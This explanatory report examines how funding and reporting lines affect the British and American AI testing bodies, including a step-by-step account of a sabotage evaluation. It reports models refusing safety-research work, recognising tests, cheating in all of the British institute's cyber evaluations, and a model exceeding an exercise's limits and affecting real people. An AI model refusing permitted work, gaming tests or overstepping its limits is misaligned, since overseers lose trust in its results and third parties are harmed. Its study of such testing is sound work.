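# Can a national AI safety taskforce be effective if it is under-funded or reports to a head of government?

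## What is a national AI safety taskforce, and when is it effective?

A national AI safety taskforce is a temporary government unit that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, and warns ministers about their dangers. It has a narrow mission, usually a leader from outside the civil service, and exemptions from some normal procedures. An AI safety institute does similar work as a permanent body. Britain created a taskforce in 2023 and turned it into an institute within the year, and the United States had its own institute by April 2024. Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model. Both have changed their official names, so this report calls them the British institute and the American centre.

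A government that sets up a national AI safety taskforce must decide how much to fund it and which official it will report to. People in the United States disagree about both. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that critics fear reporting to the White House will lead to altered or muted findings, while others expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

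### Why governments want their own testers

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) makes the case for government testing. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. At the time, most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard and no way for outsiders to verify the results. A developer that evaluates its own model has a conflict of interest, because it stands to earn money from the launch.

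Some tests also require secret knowledge. To find out whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which advice would help, and states guard that information closely. Ministers also need to understand the technology to write sensible rules for it. The UK government said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity".

It also limited the institute's role. The institute would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. Its evaluations have no pass mark, and a good result is not a licence.

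The American centre, housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has more mixed duties, which are listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre is the AI industry's main contact in government, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for hidden weaknesses and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The centre therefore examines American companies' models and also defends their interests overseas. That makes its independence harder to secure, if independence means the ability to choose questions, reach findings and publish them without approval from those affected.

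### One pre-release test, step by step

Pre-release testing, the evaluation of a model before the public can use it, depends on the developer's agreement in both countries. Leading AI companies promised the British taskforce early or priority access in 2023, and the American centre also relies on consent. In mid-2026 President Donald Trump issued an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by September, so outsiders could not check what companies were being asked to do (CBS News, *White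 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Once the developer agrees, the tester needs access to the model, and the depth of that access varies. The British institute's work on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is a well-documented case. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-release snapshot of the model alongside two other Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5. They could read the full chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before its answer, for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5. They could therefore learn more about Anthropic's models than about OpenAI's from the same test.

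The design of the test started from a specific way in which harm could occur. An AI company uses a model as a research assistant, and the model quietly does poor work on safety research, which leaves later models more dangerous. The team built its scenarios from four choices:

- the aim of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or, for comparison, making it better at mathematics
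- the method, such as producing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the tested model worked alone or with a user.

By changing one choice at a time, the team could see which of them affected behaviour.

A simulated office also has to be convincing, because the results would be worthless if a model behaved well only during tests. The team used Petri, an open-source program in which a second AI model plays the user and supplies the tool results. Petri's own simulations often looked fake, so the team built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, after studying its traffic. They then asked the models to tell ordinary tasks in the imitation from records of real use at the institute. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the sabotage scenarios,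 however, the models still picked out the simulations as more test-like than real work.

The model that played the user could rewind a conversation and try another approach, so one scenario might end in several ways. Souly and colleagues therefore counted results separately for the last version of each conversation, for any version, and for the average. People checked a sample of the cases that software had flagged as possible sabotage, and all of them were false alarms.

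A tester who can afford only a few runs may conclude in good faith that a model lacks an ability it has. In a separate test, the institute set OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a simulated break-in to a company network with 32 stages, which would take an expert about 20 hours by hand. The model completed it in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Today. If a model's true success rate is one in five, a single attempt will fail 80% of the time, and three attempts will all fail about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

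The report on Claude Opus 4.5 was reassuring, with reservations. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model would have sabotaged the work. With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. The team added that their test could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of escaping detection. They called the result "initial evidence" against the risk, and one test of this kind can't provide much more than that.

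After the report, the developer decides whether to strengthen its safeguards, delay the launch, restrict who may use the model or release it unchanged. The government can brief its security agencies and allies and try to persuade the developer. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the British institute cannot compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release. No rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines to provide a model, so a list of the models the institute has tested does not show how many it requested but did not get.

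### Names and homes

The table gives the official names in order.

| Date | Country | Name | Home or reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Britain | Foundation Model Taskforce, later Frontier AI Taskforce | Chair reports to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary |
| November 2023 | Britain | AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| By April 2024 | United States | US AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department |
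| February 2025 | Britain | AI Security Institute | Same department |
| June 2025 | United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| July 2026 | Britain | AI Security Institute | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
| By October 2026 | United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Still NIST, with reports of an informal line to the White House |

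Some institutes changed their emphasis along with their names. Britain's switch from "safety" to "security" accompanied a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, according to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* dates the switch to 14 February 2025. The US dropped "safety" from its institute's name four months later. Nextgov reported in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted more attention to the potential of commercial AI, though the centre would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

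The latest American name includes the words "Super Intelligence" because of an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines the new term as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The new name therefore did not give the centre a new kind of system to study.

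Two British taskforces are easy to confuse, partly because the governments that created them both cited the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce as their model. The 2023 taskforce did safety research and grew into the British institute. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, as the UK government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which dates from July 2026, directs the government's overall AI strategy and promotes the use of AI in public services. In the same reorganisation, the government abolished the science department, as MLex reported in *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026), and the institute moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change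 at the heart of government* (2026) places the new taskforce in that office too, but lists the institute separately. The United States also has a Super Intelligence Task Force, which is under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and is a different body from the American centre.

### What counts as effective

The effectiveness of a national AI safety taskforce can be judged by its access to models and staff, the soundness of its findings, its effect on decisions, and whether it survives changes of leader.

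Access covers how many important models a body sees, how early and in what depth. It also includes staff, because a model is of little use to a body with nobody able to test it. The AI Security Institute says it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years by December 2025. That figure does not show how early or in what depth the institute saw each one.

Findings are sound if the test measures what it is meant to measure and the tester states the test's limits. Automatic scores alone are not enough. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a tester who counted successes without reading the transcripts could credit a model with skills it had not shown.

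A taskforce's effect on decisions is the hardest to observe. A company that repairs a weakness after a private warning may have been about to repair it anyway. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes companies and the institute using test findings to strengthen safeguards. This account is plausible, but it comes from the government that runs the institute. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that testers could still find some way around the safeguards of every system they examined. Stronger evidence would be a company delaying a launch, or a minister changing a rule, because of a particular finding.

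Survival means the body and its main task continue under a new president, prime minister or minister. A new name does not count as failure if testing continues.

A body can do well on one measure, such as survival, and badly on another, such as staffing. The American centre began under President Joe Biden and still existed almost two years into the term of a successor from the other party. But ABC News reported that by November 2026 it had lost staff and had no permanent leader.

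### Too little money, and for whom the body works

A body is under-funded if it has too little money for its assigned tasks. Having less than a foreign counterpart is not enough to show this. The American centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. That might be enough to test one kind of risk in a few models, but the duties NIST lists for the centre are much wider.

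The cost of a task also depends on how reliable the answer has to be. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An underfunded taskforce can therefore get a falsely reassuring result, which is harder to notice than a cancelled test. Some failures have causes other than a lack of money. The American centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and a larger budget would not obviously have prevented that.

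A reporting line identifies the official or minister who directs a body, receives its findings and can overrule it. A government sets down a formal line in a law, an order or a public announcement. An informal line consists of whom staff actually brief and whose instructions they follow. The two can differ, and the American centre is the clearest case. The US Department of Commerce stated in 2025 that the centre would stay within NIST, and formally it remains there. Yet in about April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, and the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior staff report to them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. In November two former officials, who spoke anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House line was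 informal. Evidence of informal lines is often anonymous or second-hand, because governments seldom announce them. Such lines also make it less clear who is responsible, so Congress may not know which official to question if a finding changes before publication.

A formal reporting line to a head of government may apply to only one person. Lord Vallance, who chairs the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, reports directly to the Prime Minister, but the taskforce reports to the AI minister and the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant. Britain's AI Security Institute belonged to the science department before it moved in July 2026, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to the institute.

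## How much money does the work take?

Whether $10 million a year is too little for the American centre depends on what the work costs. A testing body pays for technical staff, computing, outside contractors, secure facilities and sometimes grants to other researchers. The British institute's job advertisements and grant announcements show salaries and grant sizes, but the other costs have to be estimated.

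### Staff and pay

The British institute pays its engineers a civil service salary plus an allowance for technical skill. A 2025 advertisement for one of its posts, *Research Engineer- Control Team*, listed total pay of £105,000 to £115,000 at level 5, £125,000 to £135,000 at level 6 and £145,000 at level 7. The level 7 total consisted of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 allowance. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into each employee's pension, which brings the annual cost to about £126,000 for a level 5 engineer in the middle of the pay range and about £165,000 for a level 7 engineer.

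These allowances require permission as well as money. The advertised post was outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital jobs because it required deep expertise in frontier AI. A body with a large budget but ordinary pay scales might be unable to hire the people it needs.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical people into government, even though AI companies still pay more. The chance to work on unreleased models is probably part of the attraction. If so, a body that loses access to models may also find it harder to hire at government salaries.

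Technical pay is a small part of the British institute's budget. DSIT (2026), the science department that ran the institute until July, counted over 100 technical staff in its last annual report. One hundred engineers at levels 5 to 7 would cost between £12.6 million and £16.5 million in pay and pension, about a fifth to a quarter of the £66 million the institute had for 2025/26. The rest has to cover managers, policy staff, computing, contractors, buildings and grants, as well as any technical staff beyond the first hundred.

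### Computing, contractors, secure rooms and grants

A testing body needs its own computers to run openly available models and to train small models for research. It also has to use commercial models, which usually run on the developer's machines. Each attempt at a long task uses computing that either the tester or the developer must pay for.

The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Those machines are worth over 22 times the institute's annual budget, though other researchers use them too. The government pays for them from a different part of its accounts. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists a twentyfold expansion of Britain's public AI computing separately from the institute's award.

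The cost of using commercial models depends on how certain the tester wants to be. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the chance that it fails all of *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds one time in 20 will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 59 attempts, or 299 if the model succeeds one time in 100. Rare successes matter because an attacker with a stolen or openly available model can keep trying.

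The cost of each attempt also varies. A model can answer a short chemistry question in seconds, but a simulated break-in like the one the British institute gave GPT-5.5 requires a long chain of actions, each of which uses computing power. As models become able to handle longer tasks, testers need longer tests to find their limits.

Outside contractors supply skills that a body needs only now and then. A virologist, for example, can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work. Secure facilities are rooms and computer systems where staff with security clearance can handle secret material. A team of 20 needs them almost as much as a team of 150 does, so they take up a larger share of a small budget. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI* (2024), a complaint about the American centre's funding by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, described the centre's first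 home as "a leaky building".

Grants are the easiest cost to cut, because a body can test models without funding anyone else's research. The UK government announced a £5 million fund for the institute to award in grants of up to £200,000 a project, enough for at least 25 projects. The institute puts its total grant funding at more than £15 million. Grants also take up staff time, since someone has to choose and supervise the projects. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the institute not to become a research funder because doing so could overstretch its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset.

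### What $10 million and $100 million buy

Suppose one government gives its testing body $10 million a year and another gives $100 million, and both bodies pay British salaries. The following assumptions allow a rough estimate of how much testing each could do.

- A pound is worth $1.34. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used this rate in October 2026 to convert £120 million into $161 million.
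- Each technical employee costs $250,000 a year. Pay and pension for the level 5 engineer come to about $169,000. The rest is an estimate for payroll taxes, managers and support staff.
- Each technical employee spends 22 weeks a year running tests, and the rest building new ones, briefing officials or on leave. This is an estimate.
- One test covers one kind of risk in one model and takes three people six weeks. This is also an estimate.
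- Each test has 20 tasks, and the model attempts each task ten times. The British institute gave GPT-5.5 ten attempts at its simulated break-in; the number of tasks is an estimate.
- Each attempt costs $500 in computing, so a test costs $100,000. The $500 is a guess, and the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

The division of each budget is an assumption too. It gives the smaller body no grants and a larger share for secure facilities.

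| | $10 million a year | $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | $5 million (20 people) | $37.5 million (150 people) |
| Computing | $2.5 million | $35 million |
| Contractors | $1.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Secure facilities | $1 million | $5 million |
| Grants | None | $10 million |
| Tests the staff have time for | 24 | 183 |
| Tests the computing budget covers | 25 | 350 |

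The smaller body could run 24 tests a year, enough to check six models for four kinds of risk each, or 24 models for one. The larger body could run 183, enough to check 15 models for 12 kinds of risk each. The British institute checked about 15 models a year in its first two years.

The British figures allow a rough check on the $100 million budget. At one hundred technical staff for £66 million, a $100 million body would have about 113, who could run 138 tests. The British institute has more than a hundred technical staff, so the number for a $100 million body should be somewhat higher than 113, but 150 may still be too high.

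Giving each task 100 attempts instead of ten cuts the chance of missing an ability that appears in one attempt in 20 from 60% to less than 1%, but raises the computing cost of each test to $1 million. At that price, the smaller body can afford two tests a year and the larger one 35. A manager with $10 million therefore has to choose between many quick tests that may miss something and a couple of thorough ones.

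Higher pay would have a similar effect. If a body had to spend $750,000 on each technical employee to compete with AI companies, the smaller staff budget would cover six people and the larger one 50. The smaller body could then run only about seven tests a year. An American centre competing for engineers with OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have to pay more than the British rates used here, even if it did not match the companies' pay.

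Developers can reduce the cost of testing by letting testers use their models for free. The British government has accepted such help for a different body, a new laboratory for detecting biological threats. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits, while the government is putting in £100 million. Such a gift would be more awkward for a body that judges the donor's own models, because the company could make testing harder by withdrawing the credits.

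### The two British totals

The government awarded the British institute £240 million in its June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. In November 2026, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News put the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, which implies about $80 million a year. The two figures could be compatible if the £240 million covers several years.

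The £240 million covers four years. DSIT's research and development plans (2025) set out £66 million for 2025/26, then £60 million for each of the next four financial years. At $1.34 to the pound, £60 million is about $80 million, so the two figures agree. If we used the £66 million still listed on the institute's website, the American budget would be closer to one-ninth of the British one.

The plan cut the institute's yearly budget by £6 million, or 9%, from 2026/27 and then held it flat, with no allowance for inflation. DSIT described the money as funding to "maintain current operations". It warned that its figures were a guide and might not match what it eventually spent.

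The government changed the plan before its first year was over. The October 2026 Budget included £120 million for the institute, which HM Treasury described as additional investment (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). In its announcement, the Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's annual budget to £100 million, or about $134 million, and the American centre would have about one-thirteenth as much. If the government spent it all in one year, the institute would have £180 million, and the American centre would have about one twenty-fourth as much.

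Some of this money will pay for extra work. HM Treasury said the investment would support technical standards as well as testing and research. A bigger budget does not relieve under-funding if the workload grows at the same rate.

### Comparing countries

The Center for AI Policy found in September 2024 that Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore had all announced larger budgets than the United States, which had authorised at most $10 million for the 2024/25 financial year. Japan had not yet announced a budget, and South Korea and Australia were still planning their institutes.

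| Body | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | £66 million | 2025/26 | DSIT |
| British institute | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | DSIT |
| British institute | £120 million extra | Announced October 2026, years not stated | HM Treasury |
| American centre | $10 million | Each year, as of November 2026 | ABC News |
| EU, Canada and Singapore | Each more than the American $10 million in total | Announced by September 2024 | Center for AI Policy |
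| Japan | No budget announced | As of September 2024 | Center for AI Policy |
| South Korea and Australia | Institutes still planned | As of September 2024 | Center for AI Policy |

The ranking depended on how the group counted funding. The United States came last by total funding announced. That measure makes a country that announces five years of funding at once look more generous than one that approves the same annual amount one year at a time. The group acknowledged that the comparison looked different per year, but still called American funding "middling at best". It also had to assume that the EU's money would last five years, because the EU had not specified a period.

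Even yearly totals can mislead. The British figure leaves out the public supercomputers, which another country's institute might have to rent, and newer British bodies with related jobs. Koopman lists a £40 million unit to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, and a £70 million centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Counting these would make Britain's spending on AI security look much larger, although the institute would have no more testers than before.

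Some staff cost a body little or nothing. The British institute takes people on secondment, so another employer may keep paying part or all of their salary. The head of NIST, the American centre's parent body, is also the centre's acting director. This probably saves the centre a salary, but it gets only part of its leader's time.

One country's spending can also help another. The British institute built Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and made it free for anyone to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that other national institutes and independent testers already use it, including in the United States. The American centre therefore doesn't need to pay for every tool it uses.

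### Is there a minimum?

Some people believe a testing body below a certain size cannot keep up with AI developers. The Center for AI Policy made a version of this argument in 2024. Opponents of compulsory testing often say the methods are too immature, and one of the American centre's jobs is to improve them. If the government gives the centre too little money to do that, the methods stay immature and the objection remains. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money, according to ABC News. A company that expects the centre to test its models has some reason to prefer competent testers, though it may also hope that a stronger voluntary system will make binding rules seem unnecessary.

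Company spending appears to support the argument. The Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon, quoted in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, estimated in July 2026 that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion a year on AI. At that rate, their spending would match the British institute's planned £60 million in just over an hour and the American centre's $10 million in about eight minutes.

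Comparing a tester's budget with AI companies' spending is less useful than it looks, because much of the companies' money goes on data centres and chips for training models and serving customers. A tester doesn't have to build a model to find out whether it gives good advice on making a nerve agent. It does have to keep up with the pace of releases and the range of dangers. If it also had to match the companies' spending, a $100 million body would fail as surely as a $10 million one.

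The pace of releases does create something like a minimum, because the American government asks for no more than 30 days with a model before launch. In the worked example, eight or nine of the smaller body's 20 technical staff are running tests at any time. Over 30 days they can do about 36 weeks of work, just enough for two tests. If everyone dropped their other work, the body could manage four. If two companies sent models in the same month, each would get one or two tests. The larger body has about 63 people testing at any time and could run 15 tests in 30 days. Even this is optimistic, because adding people to a test does not always make it finish sooner.

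Losing staff also disrupts small teams more. A team of 20 divided equally among four kinds of risk has five people working on each. If two biologists leave, the body may have to stop testing models for biological weapons risks until it replaces them, and developers will not delay the next important model in the meantime. The American centre has already lost staff.

The case for small teams depends on choosing a narrow job and doing it well. The British institute's study of whether Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research covered one kind of risk in four models. That counts as four tests in the worked example, so a $10 million body could do six such studies a year. AI may also help a small team do more, as it did in that study, though using it to save hours adds to the computing bill.

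Depth of access matters at least as much as the size of the team. No realistic increase in budget would have let Souly and colleagues read the working text of OpenAI's model as well as Anthropic's. A large budget does not guarantee access either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access returned only after 17 days. At the time, the institute's *Misuse Red Team* job notice described it as "the world's largest and best-funded team" of its kind.

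Both sides are therefore right, but about different jobs. A body with $10 million, good access and one or two kinds of risk to study can produce useful findings. NIST has given the American centre far more to do. If the centre tested only for cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, its 24 tests would cover eight models a year, about half the number that the British institute studies. It would have no tests left to look for the hidden weaknesses in foreign models that NIST also wants it to find. Its staff would have to write standards and represent American interests abroad in the weeks set aside for building new tests. On these assumptions, the centre is under-funded for its duties. Halving the computing cost of each test would not fix this, because staff time would run out before the computing budget did.

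The amount a body needs is also likely to change from year to year. If longer tasks and more attempts raised the cost of a test by a quarter every year, a flat budget would pay for about half as many tests after three years. Cheaper computing would offset some of that. In 2025 the British government planned to hold its institute's funding flat until 2030, but a year later it added £120 million.

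## What has the British body achieved, near the Prime Minister and further away?

Britain's testing body began close to the Prime Minister, spent more than two and a half years in the science department and returned to the centre of government in July 2026. Its record therefore gives some idea of how much the reporting line matters. But the budget, the staff and especially the AI models also changed over those years, so a good result in one period is weak evidence that the reporting line produced it.

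### The 2023 taskforce

The taskforce was closer to an ordinary part of government than its link to the Prime Minister suggests. In a progress report that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself a start-up but said it played by the same rules as the rest of government. It belonged to the science department, whose most senior civil servant was responsible for its spending and whose ministers answered for it in Parliament. The Treasury applied its usual controls. The taskforce was unusual in that its chair, Ian Hogarth, could go to the Prime Minister as well as the Technology Secretary.

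Hogarth's most urgent problem was staff. When he arrived in June 2023, the department had about 1,500 civil servants, and only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher. Rajkumar had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to take the job. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth counted more than 50 years of experience across the team, with recruits from DeepMind, Microsoft and AI safety research groups. The second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023), gives a total of 150 years by 30 October.

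Total years of experience is an odd way to measure a team, because 15 people with ten years each and 50 people with three years each both come to 150. It also doesn't show how much time people gave to the job. Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford, for example. Still, a department with one specialist in June had a research team by the autumn, even though Hogarth had to compete for recruits with companies that were raising huge sums.

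Outside partners supplied skills the team lacked. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on the overlap between AI and cyberattacks. The founders of another non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, came on secondment to design tests of how models affect society. The taskforce had 11 partners by the end of October. It relied on No 10's data science team for computing, and it helped the department and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer.

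The taskforce had less to show on access to models. Hogarth wrote that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to "deep model access", a commitment the Prime Minister had already announced. He did not define the phrase, which could cover anything from using the customer product before its release to inspecting a model's internal workings.

The companies kept at least part of the promise. In November 2024, on its first anniversary, the AI Security Institute listed all three among the developers that had worked with it to test their most advanced models. By then it had evaluated 16 models, but it did not say how many of them it had tested before release, and it also tested models that were already public. The institute's later sabotage tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models showed that the depth of its access was still uneven.

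By the four measures of effectiveness, the taskforce did well on staff but had only promises of access to models. In September it had no findings to judge, as Hogarth's team was still preparing research to present at the AI Safety Summit that Britain would host on 1 and 2 November. Its effect on decisions is hard to separate from the summit's. The taskforce survived as a permanent institute, which outlasted the Conservative government that created it.

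Hogarth's account contains some direct evidence that the Prime Minister's backing helped. The Prime Minister announced the companies' promises himself, and chief executives probably find it harder to refuse a prime minister than a junior minister. No 10 also released Ollie Ilott, who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, to become the taskforce's director. But the department deserves some of the credit. The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had recruited Rajkumar before Hogarth arrived, and Hogarth thanked her for bringing more AI researchers into government.

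### In the science department

In its first year, the institute developed several ways to test models, because no single test could show whether a model was dangerous. Automated tests asked a model hundreds of questions to quickly gauge its knowledge. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat worked through realistic scenarios with the model. The institute also ran "human uplift" studies, which resemble medical trials. Researchers gave people such as novices or computer science students access to AI and measured whether it made them better at a potentially harmful task.

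Uplift studies measure how much a model helps someone carry out a task, which the quicker tests can't. A model may score highly in a chemistry quiz and still be little help to a novice, who might misread its advice or not know what to ask next. A lower-scoring model that explained each step patiently could be more useful. The studies take longer, though, and need volunteers.

The institute kept some of its results private because they contained sensitive material. That is reasonable for a test of whether a model can help with a chemical weapon, but it means that people outside government can judge the soundness of only the work the institute publishes.

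The institute's published work is fairly sound. The institute disclosed that models could often recognise its sabotage simulations and had cheated in its cyber evaluations, which it could have left out if it had only wanted to look authoritative.

The institute's staff grew much faster than the number of models it evaluated. It evaluated 16 in the year to November 2024 and had studied more than 30 by December 2025, so it added about as many in the second year as in the first, if it counted them the same way. By its last annual report in the department, it had over 100 technical staff. The extra staff seem to have worked on longer tests, research on safeguards and questions such as sabotage, rather than on evaluating more models each year.

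The institute's influence abroad also grew. It signed an agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024, and the two ran several joint tests. The institute also staffed an international scientific review of AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with experts from 30 countries. At a summit in Seoul that May, which Britain co-hosted, 16 AI companies agreed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. By November there were ten similar institutes in an international network. Diplomats and ministers did much of this work, but the institute gave them technical expertise that most governments lacked.

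### From "safety" to "security"

As Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle changed the institute's name in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on security risks, including crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He had also said that the institute's work "won't change", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, but the article predicted that the institute would drop its focus on bias and free speech.

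Kyle was right that security was not a new subject, since the UK government put both safety and security within the institute's scope when it founded the institute in 2023. But the taskforce had also brought in the Collective Intelligence Project to design social tests, and a year later the institute still listed effects on society among the subjects of its evaluations. If that work shrank after the change of name, the institute lost part of its original role even though its budget and staff did not shrink.

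The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected for a different reason. It was concerned about the British institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, which it took as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. If the armed forces came to depend on models with weaknesses that hackers can exploit, those models might themselves endanger national security. An institute that helps the military adopt AI could also find it harder to warn the military against it.

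After the change, the institute kept working on the danger that people might lose control of AI. In *AI Security Institute*, a written answer to Parliament in October 2025, the government minister Lloyd of Effra (2025) still included autonomous systems among the risks that the institute studied. Its most prominent warning so far, the letter of November 2026, is about this danger.

### Growth under a junior minister

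By October 2025 the institute was a long way from the Prime Minister, at least formally. Kanishka Narayan, then a parliamentary under-secretary (the lowest rank of minister), told Parliament in another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute "reports directly to me" (Narayan, 2025).

This weakens the case for having a testing body report to the Prime Minister. The institute grew and built a research programme in the department, under a junior minister, and the big American developers went on cooperating with it. That suggests it did not need a line to the Prime Minister to hire good people or get models. The department also obtained a four-year budget for it.

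Supporters of a reporting line to the Prime Minister can reasonably reply that the institute was still relying on what it had gained in 2023. Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister at the time, had already secured the companies' promises and put AI safety on the diplomatic agenda. Engineers who joined in 2025 joined a team with an established reputation. One of the institute's leaders also advised the Prime Minister, which gave it an informal route to No 10.

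On this reading, a head of government is most useful when a body is new and has only political backing to offer recruits and companies, since later the body can offer its own record. The British case fits this explanation, but one case can't confirm it. A taskforce that started with the same money under a determined Technology Secretary might have done as well.

The institute's growth also doesn't show that ministers listened to it. In May 2026, when an MP asked how the government was making sure that AI was developed responsibly, Narayan named the institute first among three measures, according to Westminster Brief. That shows he valued it, or at least found it useful to mention, but not that it changed a decision.

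### Back to the Prime Minister's office

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and reorganised AI policy within weeks. The Cabinet Office's announcement was mostly about the new AI Taskforce and mentioned the institute's move in only one sentence.

The sentence did not name the minister who would oversee the institute. It was probably still Narayan. Burnham had made him AI minister, with the right to attend Cabinet, and he also led the new taskforce. So the institute may have moved closer to the Prime Minister mainly because its minister did. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of the science department that Burnham had abolished.

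Within two weeks of the announcement, the institute published an embarrassing report about its own work. During a cyber evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did in such tests, but it has since ended this practice.

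The incident counts against the institute's methods, because a test of dangerous abilities should not itself cause harm. But the report's publication is evidence of the institute's independence, since No 10 had just taken responsibility for it and had an interest in good news. The report also prompted a developer, Anthropic, to investigate its model's behaviour in the test and publish its own assessment in October.

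### When Washington withheld the models

The institute's worst loss of access came after it had moved to the Prime Minister's office. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to a group of American organisations. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never before released a model without submitting it to the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic, which was true in general but did not address Mythos 5.1.

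The reason became clearer on 24 September. The White House request to withhold new models from the institute came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and went to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Politico report relayed by Stan (2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The affected models included Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

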